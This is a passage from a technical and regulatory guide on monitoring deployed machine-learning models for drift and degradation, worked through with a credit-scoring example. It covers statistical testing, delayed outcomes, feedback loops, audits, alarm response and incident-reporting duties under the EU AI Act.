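Forty daily tests at the 5% level produce two false alarms a day on average. If the tests are independent, at least one gives a false alarm on 87% of days without drift. Tests on correlated inputs, such as income and rent, tend to give false alarms on the same days, but the average is still two a day.

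The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, giving 0.125% for each of the 40. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 5%, which can still mean about 18 days with false alarms a year. The stricter level also makes real changes harder to detect, so the lender needs about twice as many cases to have the same chance of finding a given change. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but this report relies on the arithmetic instead of his experiment, because his detailed counts are the same with and without the correction, and his corrected threshold is 0.007, although 5% divided by 14 inputs is 0.0036.

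Testing repeatedly over time causes the same problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that someone who checks a model's calibration every day at the 5% level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect in systems that evaluate language models. A common test, repeated after every observation without correction, raised a false alarm in 75% of drift-free streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

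If the lender tests the last 1,000 applicants after each new one, successive windows overlap almost entirely and their results tend to agree. Cobb and Van Looveren found that, with such overlap, detectors using the threshold for a single test raised false alarms far less often than the nominal level allows, so they also missed real changes they could have caught. Whether or not windows overlap, the lender cannot tell from the nominal 5% how many false alarms to expect.

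The lender has two better options. It can draw many artificial months from the reference data, run the whole set of tests on them, and adjust the thresholds until the number of alarms is acceptable. It should then confirm the result on a second set of artificial months. Alternatively, it can use an anytime-valid test, which limits the chance of a false alarm however often someone checks the results. Such a test works like a gambler who starts with €1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If nothing has changed and the bets are fair, the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 5%, so the test raises an alarm at €20. This test detects changes later, by about 20% in the experiments on simulated streams in *What Changed?*.

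Some detectors have two alarm levels. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a typical design gives a warning at 95% confidence and reports drift at 99%. A lender could collect the warnings in a weekly list and interrupt people only when the detector reports drift.

### Changes the lender expects

Some changes return every year. Applications for small loans may rise before Christmas, and students may apply in September. If the lender compares December with a full year of reference data, it will get the same alarm every year. Many teams respond by making the detector less sensitive, but *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) points out that this also hides the changes they want to find. The paper proposes that the user name a context that may vary, such as the time of day, the weather or the mix of known groups. The detector then reports only differences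 that the context does not explain.

A lender can do a simple version by hand. Suppose 40% of applicants who use the app have high debt, compared with 20% of those who visit a branch. In a normal month, 30% of applicants use the app, so 26% of all applicants have high debt. In December 60% use it, so the lender should expect 32%. The change of channel explains a rise to 32%, but if the lender finds 40%, something else has changed too.

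The lender must choose the context carefully, because the detector does not flag changes that the context explains. If the model is less accurate for people who use the app, the lender needs to know when their share grows, so it should monitor the mix of channels separately.

### The monitoring plan

AESIA recommends documenting each indicator's data source, normal range and associated risk. The plan should also list every monitoring task with its purpose, frequency, person responsible and method of recording the result. It should include a draft incident report and cover the staff's training. AESIA separates continuous monitoring, which can run automatically, from periodic reviews of measures such as accuracy that depend on later outcomes.

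These headings leave out several choices that determine whether an alarm means anything, including the reference data, the window and the treatment of repeated tests. An entry for the debt ratio could include them like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The model faces more applicants with high debt than the lender planned for |
| Indicator | Shares of applicants in three debt bins |
| Data source | Application log, with supplier and model version |
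| Reference | All 10,000 applications from the year before release: 50%, 30% and 20% |
| Window | One month, about 830 applications; smaller groups every six months |
| Expected changes | More app users in December; compare within each channel |
| Practical threshold | Expected default rate more than one percentage point above the reference |
| Statistical threshold | p-value below 0.125%, because 40 tests run each month |
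| First check | Units, missing values and changes of supplier |
| Person responsible | Head of the data team, who records the cause of each alarm |

With 830 applicants, the shift to 40%, 30% and 30% would exceed both thresholds in this plan, since it raises expected defaults by two percentage points and gives a chi-square statistic of 58. It would not exceed the usual PSI limit of 0.1.

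## Measuring performance when true outcomes are late or missing

After an alarm on the debt ratio, the lender knows that its applicants have changed, but only true outcomes can show whether the model is still as accurate as the provider declared under Article 15. The lender waits a year to see whether an approved applicant defaults, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have defaulted.

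### Inputs and accuracy can change separately

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in X-ray departments within weeks. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used this change as a natural experiment, with 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group and a classifier for 14 conditions. A drift test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC hardly changed. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

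This does not prove that the classifier was safe during the pandemic. The data come from one hospital group, and software extracted the "true" diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote could have hidden a fall in accuracy. The AUROC was also an average over 14 conditions. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the averages moved by less than 3%, while scores for single conditions were more sensitive.

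Drift tests also flag harmless changes in fields outside medicine. On eight public datasets, *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the PSI easily detected changes in the inputs but did not show when performance fell. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered to operations.

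It is worse when a model degrades and a test on its inputs misses it, because nobody receives a warning. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) applied four common kinds of model to 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on one year of data up to a random date, tested it at a random later date, and repeated this thousands of times. Performance degraded with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year before it began to fail, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. A test on the inputs would have given the same result for both models.

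Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity the models predicted but did not require the inputs to stay constant, so an input monitor might have given a warning in some of these cases. The deployments were simulations, all the models predicted quantities instead of yes-or-no outcomes, and the 91% includes slow declines as well as sudden ones. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) comes closer to showing a silent failure. In its simulation of a classifier with 22 inputs, precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal.

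Evidence from systems in daily use is scarcer. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

| System | Outcome known after | AUROC, before release and after month 6 | Calibration slope, before release and after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.71 |
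| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.85 |
| D: adverse outcome, from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread as widely as real ones, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. In the first six months, system A's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its slope had already fallen to 0.88. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. Missing inputs and late data were more strongly associated with the decline in calibration than changes in patient demographics, which is another reason to run the simple data checks first. These associations come from four systems and do not establish what caused the decline.

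Other models have declined less. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, the AUROC of a model that predicts death after surgery fell by a modest but statistically significant amount. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), some suicide-risk models lost over 17% of their AUROC after eight years, compared with newly trained models, while a method designed for stability lost under 8%. Because the rate of decline varies so much, a provider has to measure it for its own model rather than rely on published figures.

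### A rise in defaults that no input test detects

Suppose layoffs start to affect long-serving employees, and the true default rate for people with high debt and long employment rises from 20% to 30%. The same kinds of people still apply, so the shares of high debt and short employment and the model's scores stay the same, and every test on them detects no change. But the group's true risk is now above the lender's 25% limit, and the lender would refuse all of these applicants if it knew.

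The lender can see the change only in repayments. It approves three of the four combinations, and if these are equally common among its borrowers, the default rate rises from (0.20 + 0.14 + 0.06) / 3 = 13.3% to (0.30 + 0.14 + 0.06) / 3 = 16.7%. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the rise with

n = [ (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]² ≈ 690 outcomes.

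The lender must wait a year for the first of these outcomes. If 200 loans a month then reach their twelfth month, collecting them all takes about three and a half months, so detection takes roughly 15 months. By then, at 200 new loans a month, the lender will have lent to about another 1,000 people in the affected group, and about 100 more of them will default than the model predicted.

The calculation treats the old rate of 13.3% as exact, which is reasonable if the lender compares repayments with the model's predictions. If the lender instead estimates the old rate from 1,000 past loans, that estimate has its own error, so the lender needs about 2,200 new outcomes and detection takes nearly two years.

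More loans would help little, because most of the delay is the wait for the first outcome. A lender ten times as large would still need over 12 months. It is more useful to test each group separately and to look for earlier signs of trouble. Suppose that 40% of eventual defaulters, and nobody else, are in serious arrears after three months:

| Test | Outcomes needed | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
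| Default at 12 months, all borrowers | 690 | 15 months |
| Default at 12 months, each group separately | about 150 in the affected group | 14 months |
| Arrears at 3 months, each group separately | about 450 in the affected group | 10 months |

The two tests by group use a significance level of 5% divided by three, to allow for testing three groups. Early arrears are only a proxy for defaults. If borrowers start to miss early payments but then catch up, perhaps because employers pay wages later, the lender will get an alarm without any rise in defaults.

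Delays in learning true outcomes vary greatly between sectors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* reports that fraud takes 30 to 180 days to confirm. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a monitor that received outcomes immediately raised an alarm soon after precision began to fall. When outcomes arrived months to years late, as is realistic in mental health, the monitor raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

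Refused applicants are a harder problem than late outcomes. If short employment stops predicting default, as in the earlier example of a faithful explanation of a wrong model, the lender keeps refusing people whose true risk is only 20%. The lender can't discover the error from repayment records, because these people have no loans to repay. The few whom officers approved by override don't represent the group well, since the officers presumably saw strengths in them that most of the others lack.

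A provider that declares an accuracy figure for all applicants is therefore making an assumption about those who were refused. It would do better to declare a figure the deployer can measure, such as the default rate among approved loans at each level of predicted risk.

### Estimates made without outcomes

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, the provider can estimate its performance from the probabilities alone. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the formulas for the best-known version, confidence-based performance estimation. For 1,000 applicants, 250 in each combination, the credit model's own predictions imply:

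| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 250 refused | 250 · 0.34 = 85 | 165 |
| 750 approved | 250 · (0.20 + 0.14 + 0.06) = 100 | 650 |

The decisions are right for 85 + 650 = 735 people, so the estimated accuracy is 73.5%. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives a short proof that if S is the estimated probability that a decision is right, and decisions with a given S are right in that share of cases, the average of S equals the share of right decisions.

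This is very useful when only the applicants change. If a marketing campaign raises the share of applicants with high debt from 50% to 70%, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 66.9%. That figure is correct, and the lender has it on the day the applications arrive, a year before the first defaults. It also covers the refused applicants.

But the method works only if the predicted probabilities match current outcomes, and concept drift changes those outcomes. When the true risk for applicants with high debt and long employment rises to 0.30, 125 of the 750 approved applicants default instead of 100, and accuracy falls to 71%. The estimate stays at 73.5% because it uses only the model's predictions, which have not changed. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that such estimates typically overstate performance when calibration deteriorates. Solozobov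 also tested a combination of proxy signals on about 590,000 transactions, with artificial drift and outcomes delayed by 30 to 180 days. The combination detected every change that involved the inputs but missed concept drift that left them unchanged.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that is less sensitive to poor calibration, called average thresholded confidence. It works as follows:

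1. Measure the model's accuracy on validation data with known outcomes, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of these validation cases exceed, say 0.7.
3. Count how many new cases exceed 0.7. If 82% do, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

The method assumes that the share of cases above the threshold keeps matching the share of right answers, so a confidence of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of being right. On a large collection of everyday photographs, with natural changes in how people had collected the images, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for estimates based on average confidence. When the new images showed kinds of object that were absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds within a known class of animal, the average error was between about 7 and 18 points, and all other methods in the comparison did worse. Garg and colleagues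 tested the method on images and text, so it may not transfer to loan files. If it does, a lender entering a new market should expect errors like those for the unfamiliar kinds of object.

They also proved that no method can work without assumptions. Suppose a provider knows everything about the old data and the full distribution of the new inputs. It can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary model on the new data only if this knowledge is consistent with just one relation between inputs and outcomes. If two relations are possible, some model is more accurate under one than under the other, and the provider has no data to tell which relation holds.

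In the credit example, suppose the lender sees the share of applicants with high debt rise from 50% to 53%, with small changes in the four combinations to match. There are at least two explanations:

- More people with debts are applying, and the risk in each combination is the same as before. Then 13.6% of approved borrowers will default.
- A recession has raised the overall default rate from 18.5% to 30%, and defaulters have the same profiles as before. Then 22.5% of approved borrowers will default.

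Because the applications are identical in both cases, any method that gets the first right must get the second wrong. The provider can still use such an estimate, but it should record the assumption next to the figure ("correct if the risk at given inputs has not changed") and check the estimate against real outcomes when they arrive. Three years of accurate estimates would support the assumption for ordinary times, but would be little evidence that it will hold in the next recession.

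### Checking outcomes every week

Weekly tests on outcomes raise the risk of a false alarm, just as repeated tests on inputs do. Random variation can push any week's result past the threshold, and the team stops at the first result that does. If each test at the 5% level uses only that week's outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%. Testing all the outcomes collected so far lowers this chance, because successive tests share most of their data, but it is still more than a quarter.

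Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that permits continuous checking and ignores harmless changes. The lender would use it like this:

1. Choose an error measure between 0 and 1, here the default rate among approved loans, and a tolerance, such as one percentage point.
2. Calculate an upper bound U on the original rate from past outcomes.
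3. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound L on the average rate since release.
4. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

Step 3 differs from an ordinary test because its bound is wide enough to be valid at every moment at once with the chosen probability, while an ordinary 95% bound is valid only at one moment chosen in advance. If the average rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, however often someone checks. The guarantee requires independent cases but no assumption about the kind of drift, and outcomes may arrive late or in batches. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted handwritten digits in several ways, only moving the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate by more than their tolerance of ten percentage points. A human reader would probably consider this distortion the least harmful.

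Continuous checking can be only modestly slower than a one-off test. In the betting test introduced for input monitoring, which starts with €1 and raises an alarm at €20, the stake could grow by 25% with each default and shrink by about 4% with each repayment. At a default rate of 13.3%, these bets are fair. At 16.7%, the stake tends to grow, and it has an 80% chance of reaching €20 within roughly 1,000 outcomes. The one-off test needed 690, so continuous checking takes about seven weeks longer. These bets are designed for a rise to 16.7%, and a test that must work for any rise needs more outcomes.

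The average since release also reacts slowly in an old system. Suppose the model worked well for 24 months and the default rate then rose to 16.7%. Even if the lender knew every rate exactly, the average would take ten months to rise one point above 13.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas's remedy is to keep starting new tests and raise an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee. If the lender starts a new 5% test every month, false alarms will eventually occur, although the average time to one is at least 20 months.

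### Predictions that change the outcome

In the lending example so far, the prediction has had no effect on whether an approved borrower repays. Hospitals, however, use predictions to change outcomes. Suppose a model warns doctors about 100 patients, each with a 40% risk of septic shock. Without treatment, 40 would develop it. The doctors treat all 100 and prevent half the cases. The monitoring team counts 20 cases where the model predicted 40, and concludes that the model overestimates risk by a factor of two.

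Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success because the more effective the treatment, the less accurate the model appears. Correcting the apparent error can harm patients. If the provider recalibrates the model to predict a 20% risk for these patients, and the hospital only issues warnings above 30%, the warnings stop. Doctors then no longer treat these patients early, and 40 of them develop septic shock.

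Computer scientists call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative. Validation measures errors under P(X, Y), the distribution before anyone used the model. After release, the data come from P_f(X, Y), which depends on the model f and on what people do with its predictions. A difference between the two error rates may mean that the model has become worse, that treatment works, or both. Treatment can also hide a fault. If the patients' untreated risk rises to 80% and treatment halves it, the team observes 40%, and a model that predicts 40% looks perfectly calibrated.

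Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that withholds an artificial lung from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds the treatment and the patient dies. When the provider retrains the model on such cases, the prediction falls to zero, even if the treatment has improved enough to save these patients. A lender could create a similar loop by charging higher interest to borrowers it rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default.

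Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after release. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes work on such a loop in predictive policing, where constant retraining on observed crime repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate. The septic shock model has the same monitoring problem, although it does not learn after release. Its provider must still evaluate accuracy under Article 72, so the monitoring plan should state how people act on the predictions and which treatments they give.

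*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) warns that ignoring treatment, for example by judging the model only on untreated patients, can inflate false alarms, partly because these patients are mostly those with low predicted risk. A better approach is to weight the untreated patients. If doctors treat 80% of the patients with a certain risk profile, each untreated patient with that profile counts five times. This works only if the records contain every reason the doctors had for treating. If doctors left some patients untreated because they looked well, and the records don't show this, the estimate of untreated risk will be too low. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) similarly concludes that evaluations without experimental data need strong assumptions, give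 only a best case, or estimate nothing meaningful.

Some of the decline that Kopanitsa measured may therefore be an effect of treatment. The calibration slopes fell most in systems A and B, which prompt staff to act on high predicted risks. Successful action would make the highest predictions look too high and so lower the slope. The study cannot separate this effect from a real decline.

### Obtaining the missing outcomes

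No calculation can replace unknown outcomes, so a provider may have to pay to obtain some of them. It can do this in three main ways, each suited to a different kind of missing outcome.

| Method | Suitable when | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | The truth exists but nobody has checked it | Investigating a random sample of aid applications | People investigated without suspicion |
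| Expert relabelling | An expert can recognise the right answer | A second reading of X-rays | Experts, and patients whose files more people see |
| Held-out decisions | The decision itself prevents or changes the outcome | Approving some applicants the model would refuse | People who receive the riskier decision |

Random audits correct a common bias in official data. If an authority investigates only the families its system flags, it learns about false alarms but not about the cases the system missed. A random sample includes both. To measure an error rate of about 8% to within three percentage points, the authority needs roughly 310 audits. Most of the families audited will have done nothing wrong, and a full investigation of a household's finances is intrusive. The authority can reduce the burden by checking documents it already holds before asking for more, and by ensuring that audits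 do not delay payment.

The audit sample has to be updated as the population changes. Suppose a system is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the auditors always draw 90 men and 10 women, the proportions at release. They will find an error rate of 9.2% even if women later make up 90% of cases and the true rate rises to 18.8%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that input drift tests remain useful even where outcomes are available, because they show when to redraw the sample.

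Expert relabelling works for X-rays because the answer is largely visible in the image. The experts should not see the system's output, since automation bias would make them agree with it too often. Even then, the provider measures agreement with experts, who may all miss the same early tumours. The method cannot help with credit, because an expert cannot know from a loan file whether the borrower will default.

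*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a system's error rate by combining a small number of expert labels with many labels from a second model. Suppose the second model labels 10,000 scans and, by its labels, the system is wrong in 8% of them. Radiologists label a random 200 other scans from the same period and find the system wrong in 11%, while the second model's labels for those 200 give 8.5%. The second model therefore understates the error rate by 2.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 8% plus 2.5 points, or 10.5%. The correction removes the second model's bias on average, even if that model is poor, but a poor model makes the estimate less precise. Zhang and colleagues combine this estimate with a test that permits continuous checking, and they prove the same kind of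 limit on false alarms. The method still needs some true outcomes from every period.

A draft international standard on statistical tests of neural networks, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), would require those who adopt it to collect representative data regularly during operation and check the network against the same thresholds as before release, more often where the risk is higher. These robustness checks are easy to schedule for a network that reads scans, but if a system's outcomes take a year to arrive, the latest complete set of data is always a year old.

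Of the three methods, only held-out decisions reveal outcomes that the decision would otherwise hide. For hospitals, this usually means a trial that randomly assigns whole wards or hospitals to work with or without the model. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive, can take years and may be unethical, and that the model may be out of date before the results appear. The ethical objection is strongest when there is already good evidence that the warnings save lives. A hospital that is introducing a model ward by ward is better placed to run a trial, because it can choose the order at random and compare the wards that have the model with those still waiting for it.

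A lender would approve a random share of the applicants its model refuses. It needs about 130 such loans to distinguish the predicted default rate of 34% from a rate of 24%, just below the limit. If the model is right, about 44 of these borrowers default. They may face debt collection and a damaged credit record because of a loan that the lender expected to have a one-in-three chance of failing. The other 86 receive a loan they can repay and would not otherwise have had. Whether this is acceptable depends on the size of the loans, what the lender tells the applicants, and consumer credit law, which may forbid lending to people who failed the lender's assessment.

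The lender can reduce the harm by including only applicants slightly above the limit, offering small amounts and waiving collection costs. The results then apply only to loans of that kind. If the lender decides against the experiment, its technical documentation should state that it has no evidence of the model's accuracy for refused applicants, who make up a quarter of all applicants in this example.

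## Responding to an alarm

Suppose the lender's monthly check raises an alarm because the share of applicants with short employment has risen from 50% to 60%. The applicants may have changed, or the records may be wrong. The lender can find out, and decide what to do, in six steps:

1. Check the data feed.
2. Find the inputs and groups affected.
3. Estimate the harm.
4. Choose an action.
5. Record the alarm, its cause and the action.
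6. Confirm that the repair worked.

AESIA describes a similar sequence for a system that evaluates employees for promotion. An alert goes off because the employees' ethnic mix differs significantly from past data. The team investigates and finds that a historical dataset makes the system favour some groups over others with similar qualifications. It reports the incident internally, releases an update, continues monitoring, and files a record of the incident, the solution and the results. The alert detected a change in the inputs, but the fault was in the historical data and had probably been there since release. A team should therefore keep looking even after finding a harmless explanation for an alarm.

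CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. A lender should set its levels before the first alarm, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose levels that the current model still meets.

### From the alarm to the people affected

The log records the source of each input, so the data team can compare suppliers. Supplier A provides employment data for 60% of applicants, and half of them still have short employment. Among the other 40%, who are covered by supplier B, the share has risen from 50% to 75%. The team compares some of B's records with payslips and finds that B has started leaving some start dates blank. The lender's software reads a blank as zero years of employment. As a result, half of B's applicants with long employment now appear to have short employment.

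The lender can now estimate the harm. Each month, 332 of the 830 applications use supplier B, and 83 of those applicants have high debt and long employment. The fault raises the prediction for about 42 of these 83 people from 0.20 to 0.34, so the model recommends refusing them when it should recommend approval. About 33 of the 42 would have repaid. The fault also raises predictions for people with low debt, but only from 0.06 to 0.14, so the model still recommends approving them.

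This estimate assumes that loan officers catch none of the errors. The lender can replace it with an exact list by correcting the stored inputs, rerunning the model and noting which recommendations change. It needs the list anyway, because repairing the feed helps only future applicants, and those the lender has already refused need a new decision.

### What attributions add to the diagnosis

Tracking the average attribution of each input can speed up the search. Because each applicant's attributions add up to the gap between her prediction and the background average, any change in the average prediction equals the sum of the changes in the average attributions, provided the background data stay fixed. With the equal mix as background, the lender would see:

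| Applicants | Average prediction | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before the fault | 18.5% | 0 | 0 |
| All, after the fault | 19.6% | 0 | +1.1 points |
| Supplier A, after the fault | 18.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Supplier B, after the fault | 21.25% | 0 | +2.75 points |

The whole rise comes from employment, and only among supplier B's applicants. If the software used each month's applicants as the background data, the average attributions would always add up to zero.

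Averages can miss changes that show up in the full distribution of attributions. Mougan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Explanation Shift* (2023) with a model trained to predict the product of two inputs. They changed how the inputs occurred together and compared 50,000 old cases with 50,000 new ones. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each input separately could not detect the change, but the same test on the Shapley values did. In the credit model, suppose high debt and short employment start to occur together in 40% of applicants instead of 25%, while each still occurs in 50% of applicants. The average attributions rise by only 0.45 points each, but the share of applicants with a debt attribution of 9.25 points rises from 25% to 40%.

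Attributions can also reveal changes that do not show up in the model's scores. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a model that adds two inputs. The first input moves from the range 0–1 to 1–2, and the second moves from 1–2 to 0–1. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the average attribution of the first input rises by 1 and that of the second falls by 1. The distribution of predictions cannot change without a change in the distribution of attributions, because two cases with different predictions must differ in at least one attribution. However, these demonstrations use artificial data, and testing every attribution produces more false alarms.

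Attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they can stay the same while the world changes. In the earlier example of layoffs among long-serving employees, no attribution would change. They also miss changes in anything the model doesn't use, such as layoffs in one industry.

A change in attributions also doesn't identify its cause. If supplier B's applicants really had changed jobs more often, the table above would look the same, and the lender would have nothing to repair as long as the model's predictions were still right. Only the payslips showed that the feed was at fault.

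### Choosing an action

The right action depends on how serious the harm is, whether the lender can undo it and whether it can isolate the affected cases.

| What the lender knows | Action |
|---|---|
| The inputs have changed, but errors remain within the limits it set | Continue, record the cause and check more often |
| The cause is unknown, and the possible harm is small and reversible | Continue until a fixed date, with officers reviewing every refusal in the affected group |
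| The fault affects one data source or group | Withhold the model's output for those cases and decide them by hand |
| The model is wrong for many cases, but an earlier version still works | Return to the earlier version and review past decisions |
| Use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend the system and inform the provider and the authority |

Closer review helps only if officers can see the fault. They can check a start date against a payslip, but they cannot tell from a loan file that long employment no longer makes people with high debt less likely to default. For concept drift of this kind, extra review would take time and give false reassurance.

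Suspending a model requires a fallback. If a loan officer needs 20 minutes to assess an application without the model, 40 applications a day take about 13 hours, which is a day's work for two officers. A lender that has not arranged for those officers will be reluctant to suspend the model. In a hospital, switching off a warning system may harm patients, so staff need to keep practising the replacement procedure.

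### The duties to suspend and correct

The deployer's duty under Article 26(5) to inform others and suspend the system depends on what counts as a risk. Article 79(1) takes its definition from the EU's general market surveillance law, which covers only potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Every credit model refuses some people who would have repaid, so a wrong refusal is not necessarily a risk in this sense. But if supplier B mainly covers foreign employers, the 42 wrong refusals may fall mostly on foreign nationals, and the lender then has reason to consider a risk of discrimination.

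Article 26(5) does not mention partial suspension. A lender that keeps using the model for supplier A's applicants is relying on the argument that this use presents no risk, so it should document its evidence before continuing. AESIA's guide links suspension to cases where the deployer cannot reach the provider, but Article 26(5) requires suspension whether or not the provider answers. Banks should also read their exemption narrowly, because in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, compliance with financial services law fulfils "the monitoring obligation", which may not include the duties to inform and suspend.

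Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that the system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the provider learns that the system presents a risk, it must also immediately investigate the causes with any deployer who reported the problem, and must inform the authorities and any notified body (an outside assessor) that issued a certificate for the system.

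A provider that declared 91% accuracy and now measures 86% must at least correct the instructions for use, because deployers rely on the accuracy figure stated there. This correction is enough only if 86% is still appropriate for the system's purpose. Article 82 also lets an authority require measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

### When degradation becomes a serious incident

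Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the results in this table, so a fall in accuracy is not in itself a serious incident. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred.

| Result | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
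| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

These deadlines are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The time limit runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that waits a week to tell the provider may use up about half of the 15 days. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules of Article 73 apply to the deployer. A provider that is short of time can send an incomplete report first.

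An alarm that the lender resolves before it affects any decision is not reportable. Wrong refusals are reportable if they amount to unlawful discrimination. The law is unclear on cases between these two. The definition of "serious incident" requires serious harm or disruption in its entries on health, property, the environment and infrastructure, but not in its entry on fundamental rights. Read literally, that entry might cover a single refusal based on a wrong start date, because the GDPR requires accurate personal data. A narrower reading that excludes minor infringements is more practical, since authorities could do little with a report about every wrong record. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has broadly criticised the definition's vague and undefined terms.

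Causation is also hard to judge. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls used to miss 10 of every 100 cardiac arrests and now misses 20, including the original 10. If a caller dies after a missed call, there is an even chance that the system would have recognised the call before its performance degraded. A provider could hardly deny a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. The article refers to a link with the AI system, not with its degradation, so even a miss within the declared error rate might count.

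For medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights obligations, because device law has its own reporting rules for deaths and injuries. The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems who have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. Before it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Overwriting the faulty model with a retrained one could have that effect, so the provider should first save the model, the background data and the logs. Suspending use leaves this evidence intact.

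The original Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) announced a draft on 26 September. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the draft says reporting is meant to provide early warning, accountability, timely correction and transparency. Latham & Watkins reported that the consultation would close on 7 November 2025 and that the final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026. In its Digital Omnibus proposal later that month, the Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation. The draft is the latest confirmed version, and it predates the postponement of the high-risk rules, so providers should check for a final text before adopting its template.

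### When retraining is a substantial modification

The provider will usually retrain the model to address concept drift, because repairing a data feed does not help. If the retraining is a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

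*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, uses a recruitment system to show where this becomes unclear. In one case, the employer regularly retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. In the other, the employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's interface, which can change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. The answer in both cases depends largely on which changes the initial assessment anticipated.

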